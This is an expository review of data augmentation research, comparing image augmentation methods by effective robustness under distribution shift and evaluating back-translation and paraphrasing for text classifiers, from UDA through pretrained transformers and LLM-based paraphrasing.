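To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on changed images against accuracy on ordinary ones for 78 standard models, and fitted a trend. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy the trend predicts from ordinary images

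Suppose augmentation raises accuracy from 75% to 77% on ordinary images and from 63% to 65.5% on changed ones. If the trend predicts 65% accuracy on changed images for a model with 77% on ordinary ones, the augmentation has added only half a point of effective robustness.

One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted results on new photographs somewhat better, but models trained on those corruptions improved little on them. Only more varied training data helped with several kinds of natural change, and the gains were small and inconsistent. At best, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from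 8.6 points to 7.5.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, argued that gains on synthetic benchmarks can carry over to natural changes in images. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects such as paintings and toys (ImageNet-R), and shopfronts from Google StreetView. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50. The shopfront models were trained on recent North American images from a new camera.

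| Test images | Standard (%) | AugMix (%) | DeepAugment (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 23.9 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| ImageNet-C, blurs only | 65 | 54 | 55 | 45 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| Shopfronts, same source | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 | not tested |
| Shopfronts, older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 | not tested |
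| Shopfronts, France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 | not tested |

AugMix's gain on real blur was about 39% of its gain on synthetic blur, and the combination's was about 35%. AugMix's improvement may partly reflect better general accuracy, but the combination's cannot, because it slightly increased error on clean images. With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of about three percentage points either way, although the differences between models are more certain because they were tested on the same images.

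Augmentation barely helped with the shopfronts. Error roughly doubled in France whichever method the researchers used, probably because the buildings and shop designs looked different. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and other conditions, AugMix raised the average score from 55.1 to 57.3, but it also raised the score under unchanged conditions by a similar amount, from 77.6 to 80.4.

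The two papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that AugMix combined with DeepAugment had 11.2 points of effective robustness, so both papers support the view that augmentation can help with some natural changes. The benefit is clearest for blur and artistic style, which alter texture and fine detail, as these augmentations do. Neither augmentation can show a model what French shopfronts look like. Averaging over many natural changes hides this difference, and testing on only one favourable change makes augmentation seem more generally useful than it is.

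Hendrycks and colleagues also compared augmentation with much more data on the same network, a ResNeXt-101:

| Training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 89.8 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 88.5 |
| Pretraining on a billion Instagram images | 17.8 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 54.6 |

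ImageNet-A contains unedited photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Augmentation worked better than extra Instagram data on synthetic corruptions, but the extra data helped far more on ImageNet-A and on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Instagram has a lot of artwork, so the pretraining data probably included renditions. No model in the comparison combined augmentation with the extra data, the combination that matters to most developers today.

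*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) also found that vision transformers trained in different ways ranked differently on synthetic and natural image changes. On ImageNet-C, a synthetic test, a network trained from scratch scored 72.2%, above the 70.7% to 71.2% of three networks that had learned from a pretrained one. The from-scratch result comes from a single training run.

### What augmentation adds after pretraining

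The clearest measured benefit is on distortions that a developer can predict. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) start with two copies of the same pretrained transformer. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and sees clean images. The other, the student, sees distorted versions and learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features. The training loss has three parts:

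L = L_summary + L_patches + 50 × L_attention

L_summary is the squared difference between the two networks' feature vectors for the whole image, and L_patches is the average squared difference for its patches. L_attention is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's attention weights, which describe how much each network uses each patch. This loss needs no labels, but the researchers then fine-tune the student on labelled images with the same distortion.

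The table compares this method with plain fine-tuning on distorted images. Both start from the same pretrained network. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CAMELYON17 contains tissue images that may show tumours.

| Distortion | ImageNet-100 accuracy, plain (%) | ImageNet-100 accuracy, distilled (%) | CAMELYON17 accuracy, plain (%) | CAMELYON17 accuracy, distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
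| 90% of pixels removed | 78.3 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 76.0 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82.6 | 84.6 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 80.1 | 83.9 | 59.7 | 74.8 |

Distillation helped moderately on ImageNet-100 and much more on tissue images, where plain fine-tuning barely beat chance on a two-class task. Matching only the whole-image features gave 72% to 90% of the gain on ImageNet-100, so the other two loss terms matter less. With 90% of ImageNet-100's pixels removed, an earlier method based on CLIP did better than distillation, scoring 83.9%.

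Some of the benefit may come from the student's 25 extra epochs of training on distorted ImageNet images before fine-tuning. A baseline trained on those images for equally long would show how much the clean teacher contributes. The method also needs a separate network for each distortion. The distilled networks kept their advantage on stronger versions of the distortions used in training, but Alexis and colleagues did not test the networks on other types of distortion.

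It is less certain that augmentation still helps pretrained models with changes nobody predicted. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. In tests without misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies one class, some augmentation methods beat much larger models when the networks started from ImageNet pretraining. They did not when the networks trained from scratch. *CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and generated images. The network improved on a real dataset with changed conditions and lost little accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Neither result shows how much a web-scale model would gain.

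Web-scale models still have room to improve. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including compression and changes of brightness. The edits altered the models' internal features enough to reduce accuracy on later tasks, and fine-tuning made the features more stable without making them less useful. AugMix or a similarly varied augmentation could plausibly also help such models with unfamiliar cameras and lighting. A suitable test is ImageNet-ES, whose images were taken with a physical camera under different lighting and sensor settings (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024).

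## Back-translation with few labels

Operations such as rotation and blending have no direct equivalent for text. Back-translation rewrites whole sentences by translating them into another language and back, which usually keeps their meaning. Its best-known results come from training text classifiers with very few labelled examples, in one case only 20 film reviews.

### Two uses of back-translation

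Back-translation started as a way to train translation systems, which learn from pairs of matching sentences in two languages. Such pairs are much scarcer than text in a single language. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) took 3.6 million German sentences that had no English version, used an existing system to translate them into English, and added the new pairs to the training data of an English-to-German system. Because people had written the German sentences and only the English was synthetic, the system still learned to produce natural German.

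BLEU, the standard score for translation, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's short word sequences match those of a human translation. On news text from 2015, the synthetic pairs raised the BLEU score from 22.8 to 25.7. For Turkish to English, the average gain was 2.7 points. Translating the English half of the existing training pairs back into Turkish gave 1.7 points by itself, so new text was not the only reason for the gain.

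In *QANet*, Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018) translated text into French and back to train a model for a task other than translation, answering questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. They translated each sentence of the passage into five French versions, and each of those into five English ones, which gave 25 paraphrases to choose from. They left the questions unchanged to avoid altering their meaning. The translation models were trained on 36 million English-French sentence pairs, so this approach saves labels for the new task but still depends on a lot of other data.

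| | Training a translation system | Paraphrasing for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A German sentence | An English review with a label |
| What the program produces | An English translation | A French translation, then a new English review |
| New training example | Synthetic English with the real German | The new review with the old label |
| Main risk from a bad translation | A misleading input | A wrong label |

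Both procedures are called "back-translation", though *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) calls the paraphrasing procedure "round-trip translation". Evidence for one does not automatically apply to the other. For example, a gain in BLEU does not show that paraphrases help a classifier.

### A sentence through French and back

For example, a review labeled "negative" might read, "I would not recommend this film to anyone." A correct French translation is "Je ne recommanderais ce film à personne." Translating this back might give "I wouldn't suggest this film to anybody", a useful paraphrase with the same label.

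It might also give "I would recommend this film to anyone." The French word "personne" means "no one" when used with "ne", but it can mean "anyone" in other contexts. A system that misses the "ne" could produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and the copied label would be wrong.

Translation systems of the time made errors of this kind fairly often. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) checked translations by hand and found that 95.7% of negations survived from English to German and 94.8% from German to English. If the errors in the two directions were independent, a round trip would preserve about 91% of negations (0.957 × 0.948). Dropping the negation was the most common error in three of the four directions studied. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 directions and found that negation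 sometimes reduced translation quality by more than 60%. Newer systems probably make fewer such mistakes.

A paraphrase can also lose a key term. In Yu and colleagues' example, the "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" came back as the "Department of Preparatory Studies". Since that name was the answer to a question, they had to find the new answer in the paraphrase. They looked for the phrase whose letter pairs best matched the old answer, and discarded the paraphrase if nothing was close enough. According to *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (Li, Hou and Che, 2021), other researchers train a separate model to filter out poor paraphrases.

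Most paraphrases keep their labels. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, checked a random tenth of their augmented examples and judged 98% to 99% of the back-translations valid. The bigger problem was that about 80% of the back-translations were duplicates. When they asked for 15 paraphrases of a text, they typically got two or three different ones.

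The choice of intermediate language affects how much the wording changes. In *Back Translation Survey for Improving Text Augmentation*, Ciolino, Noever and Kalin (2021) used Google Translate to translate 1,000 English tweets into 108 languages and back. Word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for Danish, 0.63 for French and 0.45 for Japanese. Low overlap can mean a good paraphrase or a bad translation, so overlap alone isn't enough to choose the best language.

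### Beam search, sampling and temperature

A translation model builds a sentence one word at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial sentences, extends each one, and again keeps only the most probable. It is good at finding a probable translation, but its top five candidates often differ by only a word or two. Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so a word with a probability of 20% will appear about one time in five, whereas beam search might never choose it.

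*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Perplexity was 75 for human sentences, 72 for beam search and 500 for sampling. Sampled sentences were therefore much more varied, but also much stranger than human writing. One began with "Mr President", although the German original addressed nobody.

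Sampling still produced better training data for translation. It raised average BLEU from 31.0 to 33.5, while beam search reached only 31.8. Beam search did better when the model producing the translations was trained on only 80,000 sentence pairs, probably because sampling added too much noise to translations that were already poor.

Developers can control the randomness with a setting called the temperature, τ. If the model gives word w a raw score z_w, the probability of drawing that word is

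p(w) = exp(z_w / τ) / Σ exp(z_v / τ), summed over all words v

A low temperature favours the most probable words, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model is choosing between three verbs:

| Temperature | "recommend" (%) | "suggest" (%) | "endorse" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 16 | 7 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

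If each sampled word has a 1% chance of being bad, about 18% of 20-word sentences will contain at least one bad word. A round trip generates two such sentences, so about a third of round trips will contain an error. Xie and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 gave valid but identical paraphrases, while a temperature of 1 gave very varied ones that were barely readable. Temperatures from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best for their classifiers.

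### Unsupervised Data Augmentation

With 20 labelled reviews, ordinary augmentation can only produce variations on those 20. Unlabelled reviews are usually plentiful, and a classifier should give each one the same label as its paraphrase, even if nobody knows which label is correct. Xie and colleagues built their method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), on this idea. Training minimises

mean over labelled x of [−ln p_θ(y | x)] + λ × mean over unlabelled x and paraphrases x' of CE(p_θ̃(x), p_θ(x'))

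CE(p, q) = −Σ p(c) × ln q(c), summed over the classes c

The supervised loss, on the left, is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. The consistency loss, on the right, is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions for an unlabelled text and for its paraphrase. Xie and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight in their text experiments (λ = 1).

The symbol θ̃ stands for a fixed copy of the current parameters θ, and training treats the copy's prediction as a constant. Each update therefore pulls the prediction for the paraphrase towards the prediction for the original. This makes sense because the original is usually the more natural text. AugMix's Jensen-Shannon loss instead compares predictions for three versions of a labelled image, and none of these predictions is a fixed target.

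Confidence masking and sharpening also make the targets more useful. Masking leaves an unlabelled example out of the consistency loss unless the model gives some class a probability above a threshold. Sharpening makes the target more extreme by applying a low temperature to the class probabilities. For small images, Xie and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.4.

Suppose the model gives a review an 85% probability of being positive but gives its paraphrase only 60%. The cross-entropy is −0.85 ln 0.6 − 0.15 ln 0.4, or about 0.57. With the settings above, the review passes the threshold, and sharpening raises the target from 85% to 99%, so the prediction for the paraphrase has to move much further. If the review is actually negative, training on this target reinforces the mistake, because masking removes only uncertain predictions.

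With so few labels, a model can also memorise the labelled examples before it has learned much from the unlabelled ones. Xie and colleagues therefore leave a labelled example out of the loss while the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises during training, so all the labelled examples eventually count. For a network trained from scratch on Yelp-5, a set of business reviews with five possible ratings, this schedule cut the error from 50.81% to 41.35%.

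The 50.81% is almost identical to the 50.80% error they report for training without unlabelled text. Either the consistency loss had no effect here without the schedule, or the comparison run did not include that loss.

### How labels spread through paraphrases

Xie and colleagues explain UDA's advantage with a graph in which each text is a point and a line joins two texts if augmentation can turn one into the other. Ordinary augmentation passes a label only to the immediate neighbours of a labelled text, while UDA's consistency loss can spread it to every text connected to the labelled one, directly or through other texts. In their example of 15 points, four of them labelled, ordinary augmentation determines nine labels and UDA determines all 15.

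Suppose the texts form k separate groups, and a random text has probability P_i of belonging to group i. With m randomly chosen labelled examples, the probability that a new text's label remains unknown is

Pr = Σ P_i (1 − P_i)^m

For each group, P_i is the chance that the new text belongs to it, and (1 − P_i)^m is the chance that none of the m labelled examples does. With five labels and two equal groups, the chance that the new text's group has no labelled example is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With ten equal groups, it is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 59%. More varied paraphrases connect more texts, which leaves fewer groups and reduces the number of labels needed.

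The theorem has three assumptions about augmentation:

- Every paraphrase is a text that could also occur in the unlabelled data.
- Every paraphrase has the same correct label as the original.
- Augmentation can also turn the paraphrase back into the original.

It also assumes that the model passes labels along perfectly. Real paraphrases change the correct label at least occasionally. If augmentation turns "I would not recommend this film to anyone" into its opposite, a line connects a negative group to a positive one, and the graph no longer determines either group's label. But real training averages over many examples, so one bad paraphrase has little influence.

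Xie and colleagues also show that a number of labels proportional to k/ε is enough to keep the unknown share near a chosen level ε. Their proof wrongly treats equal groups as the worst case. With five labels, groups containing 1/6 and 5/6 of the texts leave 6.7% unknown, about twice as much as two equal groups. The conclusion still holds because P(1 − P)^m is less than 1/(m + 1). The sum over k groups is therefore less than k/(m + 1), so k/ε labels keep it below ε.

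### Results from 2019

The original results are now mainly of historical interest, since current language models can classify a film review from written instructions alone. The table gives error rates without and with UDA. IMDb contains film reviews and Yelp-2 contains business reviews, both labelled positive or negative. BERT is a language model from 2018. The bottom row shows error rates after training on all the labels (25,000 for IMDb, 560,000 for Yelp-2 and 650,000 for Yelp-5).

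| Starting network | IMDb, 20 labels (%) | Yelp-2, 20 labels (%) | Yelp-5, 2,500 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 43.27 → 25.23 | 40.25 → 8.33 | 50.80 → 41.35 |
| BERT-base | 18.40 → 5.45 | 13.60 → 2.61 | 41.00 → 33.80 |
| BERT-large | 11.72 → 4.78 | 10.55 → 2.50 | 38.90 → 33.54 |
| BERT-large, further trained on similar reviews | 6.50 → 4.20 | 2.94 → 2.05 | 32.39 → 32.08 |
| BERT-large, all labels, no UDA | 4.51 | 1.89 | 29.32 |

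With 20 labels, the best UDA model had a lower error on IMDb than BERT-large trained on all 25,000. The comparison slightly favours UDA, because BERT-large had no further training on unlabelled reviews.

These results measure label efficiency, meaning how accurate a classifier can become with few labels. They are not evidence of robustness, because the test reviews were ordinary ones from the same datasets. Xie and colleagues did not add typos, switch to another kind of text or search for adversarial attacks. UDA trains a model to ignore changes in wording, but these experiments did not test whether that helps with unfamiliar text.

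UDA helps less when the starting network is better. On IMDb, it lowered error by 18.0 points with random parameters, 13.0 with BERT-base and 2.3 with the further-trained BERT-large. On Yelp-5, it lowered the further-trained BERT-large's error by only 0.3 points. Further training also uses unlabelled reviews, by having the network predict hidden words in them, so it may already provide much of UDA's benefit. Further training alone beat UDA alone on Yelp-5 (32.39% error against 33.54%) but not on IMDb (6.50% against 4.78%).

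Much of the gain also doesn't depend on good paraphrases. In the Yelp-5 experiment with a randomly initialized model, Xie and colleagues also tried replacing words with others drawn at random from the vocabulary. This lowered error from 50.80% to 43.38%, nearly four-fifths of the improvement from back-translation, which lowered it to 41.35%.

### Smaller gains in later tests

In *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021) compared ten augmentation methods on 11 tasks. They fine-tuned BERT-base with ten labelled examples per class, either alone or with 5,000 unlabelled examples per class and a consistency loss. The table gives accuracy on five of the tasks.

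| Task | No augmentation (%) | Back-translation, labelled text only (%) | Back-translation with consistency loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 78.8 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| Yahoo Answers (question topics) | 56.6 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| PubMed (medical texts) | 63.7 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 60.5 | 62.0 | 61.9 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 63.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 |

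Back-translation gave the most consistent gains of the methods tested with unlabelled text, but the gains were small. Each figure is an average over three random choices of labelled examples, and the margins of error are often larger than the differences. On SST-2 with the consistency loss, the margin of error was about 21 points either way.

UDA raised accuracy by 13 points on IMDb but by only 1.4 on SST-2, although both experiments classified film opinions with BERT-base and 20 labels. SST-2's single sentences contain fewer clues than whole reviews, and Chen and colleagues used less unlabelled text. They also used the same training settings for every task, whereas Xie and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. Choosing between such settings normally takes extra labelled examples, which the count of 20 training labels would not include.

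Back-translation works poorly for some tasks. Most of the augmentations that Chen and colleagues tested, including back-translation, lowered scores on a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Translation systems tend to produce grammatical output, so back-translation may correct an ungrammatical sentence and make its label wrong.

Tasks that label every word have a similar problem, because a paraphrase can change the number and order of the words. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, copied labels across by word position for two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Back-translation raised accuracy in labelling parts of speech by 0.17 points for Hausa and lowered it by 0.35 for Fongbe. It made no difference to finding names in Fongbe. They ran each experiment only twice, so these small changes may be due to chance.

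### Paraphrases from language models

Developers can ask a language model for a paraphrase directly. In the comparison by Cegin and colleagues, language-model paraphrases trained better classifiers than older methods mainly when each label had only 5 to 20 original examples, and the advantage shrank as that number grew. Of three older methods, inserting words predicted by BERT was best in 56% of cases and back-translation in 26%. Inserting words also cost about a tenth as much as back-translation.

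Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, augmented Reddit comments labelled with rare emotions such as grief and pride. They found that direct paraphrasing changed the wording more than back-translation did but preserved the meaning less well. They measured the change in wording as the share of all the words in the two versions that appear in only one of them, and the similarity of meaning as a score from another language model, with a maximum of 1.

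| Method | Word difference (%) | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation with DeepL | 50 | 0.87 |
| Back-translation with GPT-4 | 58 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrasing with GPT-4 | 82 | 0.70 |
| Back-translation with MarianMT, a set of smaller models | 80 | 0.48 |

They conclude that back-translation and paraphrasing can match or beat asking a language model to write new examples from scratch. The simpler method of using three identical copies of each rare example also did well, raising one classifier's F1 score on the rare emotions from 0.21 to 0.33 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). A test of back-translation on rare classes therefore needs to include plain copying. Otherwise, researchers may credit the paraphrases with a gain that comes from showing the classifier those classes more often.

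## Back-translation for pretrained language models

Back-translation gives a classifier differently worded examples with the same label. A pretrained model such as BERT has processed a huge amount of varied text before its first labelled example, so paraphrases may add little. UDA's gains shrank when training started from a better network, but UDA also relied on unlabelled reviews, so a more direct test is to add back-translations to ordinary labelled data.

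### Three models on six tasks

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) ran this test on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* These models differ mainly in the scale of pretraining, which was smallest for BERT. The six datasets covered film opinions (SST-2 and RT), subjectivity (SUBJ), question types (TREC), sentence similarity (STS-B) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Training sets ranged from 500 examples to all available examples, at most 8,700.

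The researchers translated each sentence into German and back into six English candidates, then kept the one that differed from the original by the most word edits. If the original were "the acting is superb", they would choose "the actors perform superbly" (three changed words) over "the acting is excellent" (one). This rule favours variety, but it could also favour bad translations.

They compared back-translation with Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which replaces words with synonyms and randomly inserts, swaps and deletes words. For each combination of model, dataset and method, they tried 30 training settings, trained 20 models with the best setting, and averaged the test accuracy of the ten models that did best on validation data.

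The table gives the average change in accuracy across the six datasets, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

| Model and augmentation | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, back-translation | +1.1 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT, word edits | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| XLNet, back-translation | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
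| XLNet, word edits | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa, back-translation | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| RoBERTa, word edits | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Back-translation helped BERT slightly and the other two models hardly at all. More than half of BERT's total gain came from MNLI, where accuracy with 1,000 examples rose from 54.2% to 58.2%. On the other five datasets, BERT's average gain was between 0.1 and 0.9 points.

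Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped much more than back-translation. With 500 examples from SST-2, back-translation raised BERT's accuracy from 84.3% to 85.4%, but RoBERTa reached 90.8% without any augmentation.

Word edits did almost as well as back-translation for BERT, and they need no translation system. RoBERTa's 0.8-point loss from word edits is misleading, because it comes mostly from a single MNLI result with an unusually wide margin of error.

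For comparison, Longpre and colleagues cite earlier experiments with LSTMs, an older type of network, without pretraining. Word edits raised the LSTMs' accuracy by 3.8 points with 500 examples and 0.9 points with full datasets. The two sets of experiments shared only three datasets, so the comparison is approximate.

The procedure gave augmentation a small advantage because the two augmentation methods together had twice as many tuning runs as training without augmentation. But fine-tuning sometimes fails by chance, and if augmentation made such failures less common, discarding the worst ten of 20 runs would have hidden that benefit.

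### What pretraining may already supply

BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words. In "I would not ___ this film to anyone", both "recommend" and "suggest" fit the gap, so pretraining tends to give the two words similar internal representations. If fine-tuning then links "would not recommend" to a negative label, much of that learning carries over to "would not suggest". A network that starts from random parameters lacks this similarity and must learn it from examples, which back-translation can provide.

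Longpre and colleagues found some support for this explanation in film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but an LSTM classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words that appeared in no other reviews, while random samples of 100 averaged 116 such words. Augmentation and pretraining both seem to help with unfamiliar words.

The evidence is indirect because the researchers selected reviews on which both remedies had worked. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in more than the amount of pretraining. A cleaner experiment would pretrain one network on increasing amounts of text and measure the benefit of back-translation at each stage.

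### Paraphrases as pretraining text

Paraphrases can also be used before fine-tuning, as extra text for pretraining. Lee, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining*, trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in four steps:

1. They continued pretraining on the task's own texts, without labels.
2. They translated each text into German and back to make 20 paraphrases, sampling only from the likeliest words that together had a 95% probability.
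3. They continued pretraining on these paraphrases.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the original labelled examples.

In steps 1 and 3, the model predicts hidden words from the words around them:

loss = −Σ ln p(hidden word | visible words)

The loss doesn't use task labels, so a bad paraphrase does less harm. If back-translation drops the "not" from "I would not recommend this film", the model can still learn from the new sentence because it is valid English.

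The table shows results with roughly 5,000 to 11,500 training examples. "Original texts" means step 1 followed by fine-tuning, and "plus paraphrases" means all four steps. The figures are accuracy, except for Amazon, where they are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | BERT | Original texts | Plus paraphrases | RoBERTa | Original texts | Plus paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 92.2 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
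| Amazon (product reviews) | 60.8 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| AG News (news topics) | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| TREC (question types) | 96.7 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| MR (film opinions) | 86.5 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SST-2 (film opinions) | 91.0 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

Paraphrases added an average of 0.7 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa over pretraining on the original texts alone. RoBERTa's gain came almost entirely from Amazon, and its average gain on the other five datasets was 0.1 points. Most of BERT's large improvement on Amazon came from pretraining on the original reviews, not the paraphrases.

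Step 3 also gives the model more training, which might help by itself. Lee and colleagues tested this with BERT on IMDb. More pretraining on the original reviews lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 92.8%, and using word-edited reviews instead lowered it to 92.7%. Using back-translations raised it to 93.3%. The advantage is small but larger than the typical variation between runs, about 0.2 points.

### Text from other domains

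Paraphrases might help when a model is used on a new subject or style, even if they add little on familiar text. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) trained models on one domain, such as one category of product reviews, and tested them on others. Their method, SSMBA, hides some of a text's words and uses a pretrained model to fill the gaps. For some tasks, it also replaces the original label with one predicted by a model trained on unaltered examples.

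The table gives accuracy on domains that were not in the training data. The paper calls back-translation "UDA", but the researchers trained directly on labelled paraphrases, without UDA's consistency loss or unlabelled text.

| Network and task | No augmentation (%) | Back-translation (%) | Word edits (%) | SSMBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, reviews | 66.2 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
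| Convolutional network, reviews | 67.6 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 80.6 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa, ANLI | 43.8 | 42.9 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

Only the RoBERTa rows test a pretrained classifier. Back-translation raised its accuracy by 0.4 points on new MNLI genres. ANLI is a similar task whose examples people wrote to make strong models fail. On ANLI, back-translation raised accuracy from 42.5% to 45.9% on examples from the same round of data collection as the training set, but lowered it by 0.9 points on the other rounds. SSMBA's 1.8-point gain on MNLI shows that augmentation can still help a pretrained model on new domains.

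Back-translation had a more negative result in question answering. In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a large XLNet model on six datasets and tested it on six others, including biomedical questions and school textbooks. They paraphrased questions, passages or both by translating them into German and back, in 12 combinations of amount and selection method.

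Training with any of the 12 combinations gave worse results on the new datasets than training without paraphrases. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 68.1 to between 65.6 and 67.5. The best combination raised the score on the original six datasets by 0.4 points but lowered it by 0.5 on the new ones. Paraphrasing mainly difficult examples gave the worst results.

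Some of this harm may come from wrong answers in the training data. When a paraphrase changed an answer's wording, the researchers used the most similar phrase as the new answer, as in QANet, and that phrase may sometimes have been wrong. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these errors from the effect of varied wording.

Longpre and colleagues later suggested that back-translation might help only with domains that are rare in the pretraining data. Neither *SSMBA* nor the question-answering study measured how common each test domain was in that data, so the suggestion remains untested.

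### Back-translation and language models compared

Cegin and colleagues also compared the time and money needed for back-translation and language-model paraphrasing. The table shows these figures for making 15 new versions of each of 100 examples per label, with GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 as the language model, and the share of hand-checked examples they found valid.

| Method | Time (minutes) | Approximate cost | Valid examples (%) |
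|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting words predicted by BERT | 40 | $0.30 | 95–97 |
| Back-translation | 47 | $3 | 98–99 |
| Paraphrasing with a language model | 70 | $5 | 100 |

At these 2024 prices, back-translation cost less in total but may have cost more per distinct version. Most of its outputs were duplicates, so $3 bought roughly three different versions of each example, or $1 for one distinct version of every example. If few of the language model's outputs were duplicates, its $5 bought nearly 15 versions of each example, at about a third of that price per version.

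In the 2025 comparison by Radliński and colleagues, back-translation helped two pretrained classifiers, LaBSE and DistilBERT, recognise rare emotions better. The table gives average F1 scores for those emotions.

| Training data for rare emotions | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Five copies of each example | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Back-translation with DeepL | 0.38 | 0.39 |
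| Direct paraphrasing, best version for each classifier | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Back-translation with GPT-4-turbo | 0.31 | 0.31 |

DeepL's back-translations beat plain copying by 0.05 for LaBSE and 0.08 for DistilBERT. But they came from ten intermediate languages, so the classifiers may have seen more new examples than with five copies. GPT-4-turbo's back-translations helped about as much as copying, even though they scored only 0.15 for similarity of meaning, against 0.87 for DeepL's. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from repeating the rare classes.

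Asking a language model for entirely new examples carries a greater risk of wrong labels than back-translation. In 2026, Adjovi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write labelled sentences in Fongbe. These sentences lowered the F1 score for finding names by 1.8 points, while back-translation had no effect. About 30% of the generated examples they inspected marked the beginnings or ends of names inconsistently, and about 15% of the back-translated examples had misplaced labels. The researchers trained only their model's final classification layer, which may have limited how much any augmentation could help.

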